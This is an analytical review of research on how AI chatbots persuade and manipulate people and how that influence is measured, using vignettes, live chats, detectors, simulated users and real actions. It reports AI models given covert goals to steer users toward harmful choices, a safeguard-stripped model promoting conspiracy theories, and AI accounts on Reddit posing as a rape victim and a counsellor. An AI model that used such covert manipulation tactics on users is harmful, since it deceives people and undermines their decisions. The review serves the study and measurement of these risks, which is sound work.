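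People's opinions of a chatbot can also differ between a vignette and a live conversation. *Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026) compared people who viewed a vignette of a chatbot with people who talked to one. The study varied two cues that might make the chatbot seem more human: a human name and a typing indicator. These cues significantly increased how human the chatbot seemed in the vignettes but had no detectable effect in live conversations.

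The contrast with the sycophancy studies probably arises because flattery is in the chatbot's answers, whereas a name is part of the interface. In a screenshot, a name is one of the few things that distinguish one chatbot from another. In a live chat, the user learns much more from the chatbot's answers, and the name becomes a small part of the experience. If this is right, vignettes will exaggerate the importance of interface details, including some that regulators care about, such as labels and avatars. Schuetzler and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence, and there may be a small effect that they did not detect.

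Vignettes became common in chatbot research partly because chatbots were hard to build. Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney explained in a 2024 research plan that building a capable one used to take months, so researchers showed people screenshots of conversations instead. Language models have cut the work to hours. Lee, Sakashita and Ricci describe a similar trade-off in research on robots, where videos are cheaper than laboratory sessions but participants watch someone else's interaction.

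### Conversations that persuade more than text

A live conversation does not always produce a smaller effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* compared live chats with a vignette but measured different outcomes in each, so it gives no ratio of the two effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured the same outcome, people's opinions on political issues, after either a conversation or a 200-word message. Its participants were UK adults, and the conversations lasted two to ten turns.

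GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points more in conversation than with a written message, an increase of 41 percent (a calibration ratio of about 1.4). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent (a ratio of about 1.5). A researcher who had tested only the written messages would therefore have underestimated the effect of a conversation by about a third.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it had only eight results for single messages and four for conversations. The two sets of results also came from different studies, with different topics and participants. The political experiments are much better evidence because they randomly assigned people to one format or the other.

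The political and sycophancy results are compatible, because moving from a vignette to ordinary use changes at least two things. The person can talk to the AI, and the subject is her own. Only the first changed in the political experiments, since readers of the message already had their own opinions on the issue, whereas both changed in the sycophancy studies.

| | Reads an AI's message | Talks with an AI |
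|---|---|---|
| Invented problem | Cheng and colleagues, vignette studies | Sabour and colleagues |
| Own problem or opinion | *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, written message | Cheng and colleagues, live study; *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversation |

If conversation strengthens flattery as much as it strengthened political argument, by a factor of about 1.4, then the other differences between the sycophancy studies must have reduced the effect to about 0.51 / 1.4 = 0.36 of its size. The assumption could easily be wrong, because an AI can use a conversation to answer objections to an argument, whereas people raise few objections to flattery. But the calculation shows how an overall ratio can hide two large errors in opposite directions. Separating the errors would require testing a single form of influence in all four combinations, which none of these experiments did.

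Both comparisons also involve a single conversation. Repeated flattery may have effects that don't show up in one exchange, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a three-week study.

### Real conversations about invented decisions

Sabour and colleagues tested the remaining combination, a live conversation about somebody else's problem. Each participant played a user with a prepared question. The financial questions were about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Participants rated four options, talked with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

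The manipulative AI was a version of GPT-4o with a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points if the participant chose one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. It also had information about the participant's personality. A second version had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics, but it was no better at shifting people to harmful options.

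A vignette would struggle to reproduce how the AI adjusted its approach to each participant's answers and personality, because a transcript of one conversation would show readers tactics chosen for someone else. The manipulation was also fairly well hidden in the live conversations. In the financial scenarios, 87 percent of people who talked with the basic manipulative AI considered it helpful, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though they weren't asked about one.

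Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, because 49.4 percent of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option, compared with 32.2 percent of emotional decisions. But these figures include people who talked with the neutral AI, so they don't isolate the effect of manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 42.3 percent of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the basic manipulative AI and 12.8 percent after one with the neutral AI. The effect is therefore 29.5 points, close to the 33 points in the financial scenarios. With the financial figures in the paper's abstract, the financial effect is 26.5 points, which would make people slightly less susceptible in financial decisions.

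Even with the neutral AI, 28.3 percent of decisions in the financial scenarios shifted to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have been biased. Alternatively, participants may not have held their initial preferences very firmly, because they had formed them minutes earlier about a product they did not need. If so, they would also have been easier for the manipulative AI to sway than a real buyer with a budget and a reason to buy.

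Other features of the experiment could have made its estimate too low. The researchers excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might be especially vulnerable to an assistant recommending weight-loss medication or ways of coping with distress. Participants also knew they were in a study of AI-assisted decisions, and the experiments with warnings suggest that even a general reason for suspicion can make people harder to persuade. Since the study had no vignette version and no real purchases, it can't show which of these errors was larger.

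## Can raters, detectors or simulated users stand in for the people being influenced?

Live experiments are slow and expensive, so safety teams often leave out the person being influenced. They pay raters to score an AI's arguments, use software to search its conversations for manipulative tactics, or have a language model play the user. All three methods assume that an outside observer can tell how strongly a conversation will influence the person in it.

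### Rating a message and being moved by it

Health campaigns and advertisers have long tested messages by asking people how persuasive they seem. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages for which both ratings and actual effects were available. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of them, which was not significantly better than chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure might be as high as two in three.

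Some researchers defend the ratings. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people found a message and their attitudes afterwards. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* uses studies of fear-based messages to make the stronger claim that finding a message persuasive helps to cause persuasion.

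O'Keefe replies that these correlations compare people, while campaign designers need to compare messages. A smoker who already wants to quit may praise every anti-smoking advert and then quit, even if none of the adverts had any effect. In this invented example, three people see each message.

| | Ratings out of 10 | Change in opinion, in points | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
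| Message A | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 8, 12 | 5 | 8 |

Across the six people, the correlation between rating and change is 0.83, yet the message with the lower average rating works better. O'Keefe also calculated the correlation across messages in 35 studies, and it averaged about −0.05. His argument seems right even if the causal claim is true, because a message can also work in ways people don't notice and so can't rate.

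Professional experience does not seem to make people better at predicting persuasion. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals predicted the effects of 172 political messages no better than members of the public did. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance.

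With AI persuaders, ratings and effects can even move in opposite directions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by role-playing the training of one had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents. Yet they rated the agent that recommended hotels as more persuasive than untrained people did (5.23 against 4.44), perhaps because they had learned to notice its techniques. In Sasaki's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), ratings and attitude change both rose when a second AI agent in the conversation was persuaded. Ratings therefore sometimes move in the same direction as effects, but researchers can't tell when without measuring the effects.

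Measuring people's attitudes after they see a message is a better test than asking how persuasive it seems. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome measured was attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

### Two tests on one Reddit forum

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. OpenAI used the forum's posts in a test with raters, and University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of humans in OpenAI's test and the AI accounts at the 98th in the Zurich experiment. Linch thinks the gap suggests that typical experiments don't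 bring out AI's full persuasive ability.

Both figures match the original documents. OpenAI's *o1 system card* gives 78.1 percent for GPT-4o. The Zurich researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports three versions of their AI:

| | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the post | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
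| Also had the poster's inferred age, politics and other traits | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Trained on past successful comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

But the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. The Zurich figure compares the AI's average success rate with the success rates of individual users, and averaging removes much of the luck in single replies. Under OpenAI's definition, the Zurich AI that saw only the post wins 16 percent of comparisons, loses 2 percent, and ties the rest. Splitting the ties evenly puts it at the 57th percentile. The same replies can therefore be at the 57th or the 98th percentile, depending on the definition. The lower figure doesn't show that the AI was weak, since most of the ties occur because a delta is all or nothing.

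The human baselines also differed. OpenAI compared its models with human replies already known to be persuasive, whereas the Zurich baseline included all direct replies to a post, most of which fail to persuade.

The AI replies in the Zurich experiment had different advantages too. Several models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge chose the one to publish. Some accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which could make an argument more convincing than its content alone would. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because the posts were later deleted. That could have biased the result in either direction, depending on whether people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts.

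The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7 percent per comment. This rate is probably lower because it was counted differently. The accounts posted more comments than there were posts, so some comments must have been follow-ups.

The great strength of the Zurich experiment is that the people who awarded the deltas held the opinions in question and did not know they were in a study. (The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).) But the tests differ in so many ways that the gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles can't show that raters underestimate AI persuasion. To test that, raters would have to score the same replies that the posters received.

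### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges against real changes in belief. In their PUPPET study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Some got a chatbot with a hidden aim, either harmful (such as encouraging risky investments) or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

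The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Nearly all the scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, whose correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in belief change.

Even a perfect detector might have done poorly here, because the researchers measured the size of the change in either direction. The measure also counted people who moved away from the chatbot's aim and people who gave a slightly different answer the second time. Shen and colleagues also stress that identifying manipulative language is worthwhile in itself. It can reveal process harm even when nobody changes their mind.

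Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's initial rating and asked them to predict the final rating. People's ratings rose by 3.3 points on average.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average predicted change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 points | 21.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |
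| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 points | 21.3 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs change. In the detailed results, however, GPT-4o underestimated the average change, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it.

A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation between people. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, GPT-4o would correctly pick which of two participants had the larger rise in rating about 65 percent of the time. GPT-4o is much less useful for estimating how much one person's rating will change. The standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points, so predicting a rise of 3.3 points for everybody would give a typical error of about 22 points, hardly worse than that of any of the models.

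Some of the correlation may come from people's starting positions rather than the conversation. A person who starts at 95 has little room to go up, so a model given the starting point can partly predict the change without the transcript.

Errors for individuals matter less to a safety team that only wants the average effect of a tactic, since random errors cancel out in a large group, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. Llama overpredicted belief change more when the chatbot's aim was harmful, so a team that used it to compare a harmful assistant with a beneficial one would probably get the difference wrong. O'Keefe's objection also applies, because a correlation across people doesn't show that a model can rank tactics.

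Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested a task closer to ranking. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one that had not, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These scores may slightly understate the models' ability, since a poster may never have read some of the unsuccessful replies.

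The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people, so taking a vote among several models would not help much. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that raised something new.

### Simulated users

Developers already use language models to stand in for victims. In a test described in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79 percent of conversations but collected only 9 percent of the available money. Developers can use these figures to compare models in the con artist role, but not to estimate how many people would pay.

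Simulated people can be much easier to influence than real ones. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), chatbots encouraged both groups to behave in environmentally friendly ways. The real participants' attitudes barely changed, while the simulated people's attitudes shifted significantly, even when the simulations were based on actual participants.

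Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a possible reason. They tested a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the target shifted their beliefs more in response to it than to GPT-5's arguments. Among six persuaders ranked by their effect on these simulated users, the deliberately poor one came first or second.

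Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user that stores its beliefs as a network of probabilities and updates them by fixed rules. It ranked the repetitive persuader last, which is encouraging. Its conversations also scored about as humanlike as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100), compared with about 65 for an ordinary language model, but those scores came from another AI judge. The new simulator's final beliefs were only slightly closer than the ordinary model's to those of real people who had started from similar positions.

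Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with an earlier study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five topics and used confident, moderate or hesitant wording. The best simulator's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between topics were off by 8.3 points, more than the 4.6-point error from assuming no differences. All the simulators were older open models, so newer ones might do better.

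Other results are more favourable to simulated users. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing, with a rank correlation of 0.7. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) mentions a study by Kirk and colleagues in which the responses of participants and their simulated twins changed at similar rates.

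Even in ordinary customer service tasks, though, results depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the shopper changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a team relying on them could miss harm to those groups.

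### Counting attempts and choosing what to test

Simulated users are most useful for studying how an assistant behaves. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model attempts manipulation from how often those attempts succeed, and only measuring success requires realistic human reactions. When researchers are counting attempts, a simulated user mainly needs to raise the relevant subjects and keep the conversation going.

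*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, supports this use of simulated users. It paired each of three assistants with three simulated users of different strengths. DeepSeek's assistant was sycophantic in 38 to 42 percent of conversations, depending on the simulator, and the other two assistants' rates also changed little. With only 100 conversations per combination, the test could have missed differences of about ten percentage points. Another of its measures rose steeply with stronger simulators, so researchers need to repeat this check for each behaviour they measure.

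Simulators may also help choose which variants to test on people, at least when the differences are large. One of Wang and Hu's models ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did (rank correlation 0.87), even though its reliance rates were off by about 31 points. Most of that agreement probably comes from the huge difference in reliance between confident and hesitant wording. For subtler tactics, a team could include a persuader that only repeats itself, as Moore and colleagues did, and reject any simulator that ranks it highly.

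Detectors can protect users even if they can't predict how much a tactic will influence them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who saw the flags moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who did not.

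## Do changes of mind in a laboratory chat become actions?

Most live experiments on AI influence ask people for a rating before and after a conversation. A shift from 40 to 70 on a slider doesn't show whether the person would buy, sign or donate anything. Several experiments from 2026 therefore gave people a chance to act after the chat, though some of the actions were not what they seemed.

### A hidden goal and a bonus to spend

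Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Two randomly chosen groups then chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead.

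Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it.

| | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split $1,000 of pretend money between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake a further $1 bonus on the chosen split |
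| Health | Preference between two supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the chosen supplement |

The stakes were partly fictitious, because the researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and no investment took place. Participants learned this only at the end, so as far as they knew, they were giving up real money.

The researchers measured changes of opinion in two ways. Among people who started on the other side from the AI or the cards, they counted those who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among everyone else, they counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. These percentages come from the published counts:

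| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: opinion strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: wanted an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
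| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: opinion strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: wanted an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy, both versions of the AI were significantly better than the cards at changing opinions and getting signatures, but not at getting donations. In finance, both changed opinions and got more people to stake their bonus, but not to see an adviser. In health, the AI told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did, but neither version significantly affected people's actions.

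### Did the actions test the opinions?

In these results, opinions seem to turn into action in policy and finance but not in health, although action was measured differently in each subject.

The policy experiments are the clearest test. Everyone could sign a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the AI or the cards had argued for. Assuming everyone who started on that side stayed there, 77 percent of people ended up agreeing with the manipulative AI and 69 percent with the cards. About half of those who agreed with the cards signed. If the additional people who agreed with the AI had signed at the same rate, the AI would have gained about 4 percentage points more in signatures than the cards. It gained 6.7 more, and chance could explain the gap between 4 and 6.7. So people's new opinions seem to have led to signatures about as often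 as the opinions they already held.

The same calculation predicts that the share of people who donate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. The experiments' margin of error for that comparison was nearly three points, so the lack of a significant effect on donations is weak evidence about whether new opinions lead people to give.

In the health experiments, participants could pay for a trial of whichever supplement they now preferred. Suppose 10 in 100 people would buy a trial whatever the AI said. If the AI switched all 10 to the riskier supplement, the purchase rate would still be 10 percent. We therefore can't conclude from these experiments that people failed to act on their new preferences.

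The finance result has the opposite problem, because staking the bonus showed people's confidence in their own split of the money, whether or not the AI had recommended it. An AI could increase that confidence by arguing for either the steady fund or the risky one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did, and that alone could have made them more confident. The bet was also attractive, since the bonus could double or stay the same, and at worst would halve.

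The adviser measures are even harder to interpret. Someone the AI had completely convinced might see less need for a second opinion, so it isn't clear whether successful manipulation should raise or lower these measures.

### One-sided cards as the comparison

The experiments compared an AI meant to persuade people with cards that were also meant to persuade them. In policy, for example, people read six arguments for the same side.

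Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends on subtracting the effect of the cards. Among people who talked with the manipulative AI, opinions strengthened more often in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent). The cards strengthened 58 percent of opinions in health but only 17 percent in finance. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

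The AI may also have been worse at discussing health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that topic, and Akbulut and colleagues think its safety guardrails may have made it follow its instructions more closely. The experiments had no group that received balanced information, so they can't separate these explanations.

A safety team usually wants to know how much worse an assistant with a hidden goal is than one without. Because the cards pushed people in the same direction as the AI, using them as the baseline probably understates the effect of the hidden goal.

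### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency, appeals to fear and appeals to guilt. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8 percent of replies from the AI given only the goal. The two versions still did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

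Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people change their minds. Even under explicit instructions, most replies contained none of the eight tactics, so ordinary one-sided argument may explain many of the changes. Manipulation may still add to the effect. In health, explicit instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41 to 55 percent, and in finance they significantly increased the strengthening of opinions. The researchers did not count tactics in the health or finance conversations because they had tested the judge only on policy. On policy, the judge classified 95 percent of clear cases correctly, but only 57 percent of a set of harder ones.

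People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues also repeated the conversations with simulated participants. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of replies when the model had explicit instructions to manipulate and 22.3 percent when it did not, more than twice the rates with real people. Simulated users can therefore help identify which instructions produce more manipulation, but they can greatly overstate how much of it real users would encounter. The researchers attribute the gap to how simulated participants behave, but the researchers were also freer to make the model adversarial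 when no real person would read the replies.

### Different countries, different levels

Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, their opinions strengthened less often, but they were more likely to make both kinds of commitment. Americans' opinions on policy strengthened more often than British participants' did, and Americans also donated more often.

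Akbulut and colleagues sensibly warn that results from one country may not apply in another. But their comparisons don't show that the AI had a different effect in India, because they combine the people who talked with the AI and the people who read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions or try supplements in general, the same pattern would appear even if the AI had identical effects everywhere. The policies also differed between countries, so people were not reacting to the same arguments.

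### Asking for the signature

In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the AI argued for an opinion and the researchers then offered the petition. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead instructed AI models to ask for the signature itself, without revealing that this was their aim. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with one of these models or with one that discussed a neutral topic. The petitions were real and covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

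The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are two to three times as large as the one in Google DeepMind's experiments, perhaps partly because the control group heard no arguments for the cause.

The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased them by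 23.7.

The correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the strategies' effects on signing were too similar to make a relationship easy to detect. The result also conflicts with the review of 317 studies described earlier, which found that messages had similar relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The conflict may arise because two versions of an advert usually differ in how well they argue, whereas some of these strategies were meant to prompt action without improving the argument.

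An exploratory analysis gives better evidence that opinions and actions can change independently. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. So an AI can change what people do without changing what they think. One of the eight strategies barely affected support for the petition (0.02 standard deviations), yet every strategy increased signing by at least 16 points. A study that measured only opinions would miss most of these signatures.

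### Donations of a few pence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders and found that AI models moved people's political opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

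The last experiment measured donations. Participants had a text conversation with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 17 pence, nearly three times as much as the canvassers, who raised it by about 6 pence. In a revised version of the paper, the ratio is more than three. The ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from nothing to 13 pence.

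Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The firm's record supports this objection. Between 2016 and 2023 it raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. It is easier to give away 17 pence of a bonus than £36 of one's own money. The canvassers also had to type, although their job normally depends on speaking to people.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can get people to give up a little money right after a chat, but it doesn't show how much an AI could get from someone with savings.

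### Beliefs that people keep to themselves

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, studied an action that can damage a person's reputation. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against.

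In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told four newer models to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Change in the share of people who would post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | +8.8 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | +8.5 points |
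| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | +4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | −20.8 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, despite instructions to argue for it. The other three models greatly increased belief in the theory, but none of them significantly increased the share of people who would post in favour of it. When the models argued against a theory, the share who would post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

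Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, because being wrong in public is embarrassing. This is plausible, but the increases for Claude and Grok narrowly missed significance, and the true figures could be from about zero to 18 points. The contrast with debunking is more certain. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

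The researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories, so nobody posted anything. Participants only predicted what they would share, and such predictions have the weaknesses described earlier. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that intentions to share predict real sharing fairly well. Still, some participants may have been more willing to share a conspiracy theory with friends who already believed it than to admit to researchers that they would.

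### When is a change of mind a poor guide?

A change of mind is most likely to overstate the change in behaviour when people still have a reason not to act that the conversation did not remove. For example, someone who now half believes a conspiracy theory may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and someone who now admires a charity may not donate because they need the money for rent. A change of mind is most likely to understate the change in behaviour when people already agree and only need to be prompted, as many of the petition signers did.

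The woman choosing a vacuum cleaner faces neither situation if she has already decided to buy one today. Acting on a changed preference then requires nothing extra of her, so her rating of the two models after the conversation should predict fairly well which one she buys.

Her ratings would be a worse guide to what she buys if she had planned to wait. An assistant that tells her the offer ends at midnight might get her to buy immediately without changing her opinion of either model, and a study that recorded only her ratings would find no effect. Or the assistant might convince her that the $400 model is better, but she might not buy it because she has only $80 to spend.

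## What happens when people use an assistant freely?

In the experiments that measured opinions, signatures and donations, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it, often for a minimum number of turns. Someone using an assistant at home can change the subject, skim the answer or end the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI's influence under these freer conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, and everyone used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

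| | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A single conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Both figures come from one experiment on one policy, whereas most comparisons between the laboratory and ordinary life involve different people and topics.

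Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Most of the experiments they have in mind use live conversations, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to exposure vignettes, where participants' only task is to read the AI's reply.

The estimate of this small effect is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size and everyone finished, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, so the true effect of covert persuasion could be between slightly below zero and about 0.12. Adjusting for people's original attitudes would narrow that range, and dropouts would widen it. Dropouts could also bias the result, for example if a chatbot that kept disagreeing drove away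 the people it annoyed most. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third as large as the open conversation's.

Timing may explain part of the gap. If the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, its effect had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect on opinions remained a month later. Fading at that rate would reduce the open conversation's effect from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

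### Receiving a message and accepting it

A political message can fail because people never notice it, or because they notice it and aren't convinced. The political scientist John Zaller called these two steps receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Roughly,

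average effect on all users = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

In a laboratory, nearly everyone receives the message, so the experiment measures acceptance. The covert arm of the field experiment measured both steps together, and several combinations would produce the same result:

| Share of users who received the covert arguments | Effect on those users, in standard deviations |
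|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

If only a tenth of the users discussed the policy, the covert arguments were about as persuasive as the open conversation, and the same chatbot could have a large effect on a subject that people raise every day. If everyone discussed it, arguments slipped into ordinary conversation barely work, and choosing a more popular subject would not increase the effect much.

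Hiding the chatbot's aim probably didn't weaken its arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), announcing or removing the AI's persuasive intent made no detectable difference to how much its conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But an argument inside an answer about something else is shorter and easier to skim than a conversation devoted to the policy, so low acceptance and low exposure may both have contributed to the result.

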